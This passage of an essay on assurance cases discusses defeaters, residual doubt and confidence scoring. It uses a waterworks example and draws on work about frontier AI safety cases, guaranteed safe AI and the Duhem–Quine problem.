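*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes defeaters by what they attack.

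| Defeater | Target | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The farm's well has dropped since the new schedule began |
| Undermining | The evidence | The pressure gauge sticks when it is cold |
| Undercutting | The step from one to the other | The schedule may affect the farm by a route outside the model |

An unmodelled causal path is an undercutting defeater, which means the conclusion doesn't follow even if every measurement in the case is accurate and every proof is correct.

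The engineers can answer a defeater with evidence, or change the system or the claim so that the defeater no longer applies. If they can do neither, it remains as a *residual doubt*. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), somebody has to accept the remaining defeaters before an Assurance 2.0 case is complete. For the no-path premise, the operator can use a gauge and a survey to answer the defeater that the schedule may drain the farm's groundwater. The possibility of a path that nobody has thought of will remain a residual doubt, and a named person has to decide whether to accept it.

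One proposed measure of confidence is the fraction of defeaters that the engineers have resolved. If they resolve 19 out of 20, the score is high even if the remaining one is the only one that could lead to a death. Adding a trivial defeater and resolving it also raises the score. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes a fuller record of the reason for raising or dismissing each defeater, the assumption behind that decision and the severity of the possible harm. A card at the waterworks might say that the engineers dismissed the groundwater path because the well held steady for a year, and that they assumed normal rainfall. If a drought comes, a reviewer can see that the reason no longer holds and reopen the question.

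In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in a case of this kind. They took a small fragment of an argument that an AI system can't give significant help to cyberattackers. The fragment has seven components, all of which must hold. To be 95 per cent confident in the whole fragment, they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They doubt that anyone could justify such high figures for judgements about uncertain future events. If one of the seven were a no-path premise held with 90 per cent confidence, confidence in the whole fragment could not exceed 90 per cent, even if the other six were certain.

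Barrett and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities in the role of experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily accurate. Models trained on the same literature may also overlook the same path. Their recommendation to bring in outside challengers to find flaws seems more useful here, because it could raise f. They also note that a developer can choose between a strong claim with less confidence and a weaker claim with more. For unmodelled paths, trials can directly support only the weaker claim, which is a limit on the size of the effect.

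### Whether an argued premise can also be a tested one

In Genin and Kelly's sense of "verify", engineers can verify the quantities in M but can only argue for the no-path premise when it means exact absence. Tests need arguments too, however. The rule of three assumes independent trials and an instrument that detects every firing. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about testing AI systems, which has to assume, for example, that the inputs in deployment will resemble those in the tests. They ask developers for a positive safety case that uses empirical arguments, theoretical arguments or both.

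Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine held that a prediction never follows from one hypothesis alone, so when it fails, people can choose which belief to give up. If the farm's well runs dry, the operator can keep the no-path premise and blame the weather, the gauge or the farmer. Larry Laudan replied that being able to keep a belief doesn't make it reasonable to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, for Quine, standards of reasonableness are open to revision too, so Laudan's reply doesn't settle the philosophical dispute.

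The operator doesn't have to settle a premise that is hard to check if a good test can replace it with premises that are easier to check. Suppose the engineers argue from a geological map that the clay under the farm is unbroken. They can put dye in the ground near the eastern wells and watch for it at the farm. This test assumes, for instance, that the dye doesn't stick to the clay, but they can check that in a laboratory in an afternoon. The engineers can test any path that somebody has named in this way, but they can't test the claim that there are no further paths, because it gives them no particular path to test.

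Defenders of guaranteed safe AI can fairly reply that every safety strategy has this problem. But Dalrymple and colleagues seem to go too far when they claim that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets some requirement, then presumably nobody can ensure it at all. The operator may be unable to model half of what a schedule affects and still have good reason to trust it, because the town has run it for forty years.

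Their other point, that a world model makes its assumptions explicit, helps with a missing path only if the safety case states that no important path is missing. The case can also specify in advance what would count against that claim, such as a fall of 30 centimetres in the farm's well during a month of normal rain. The operator would then find it harder to dismiss such a fall as a gauge error.
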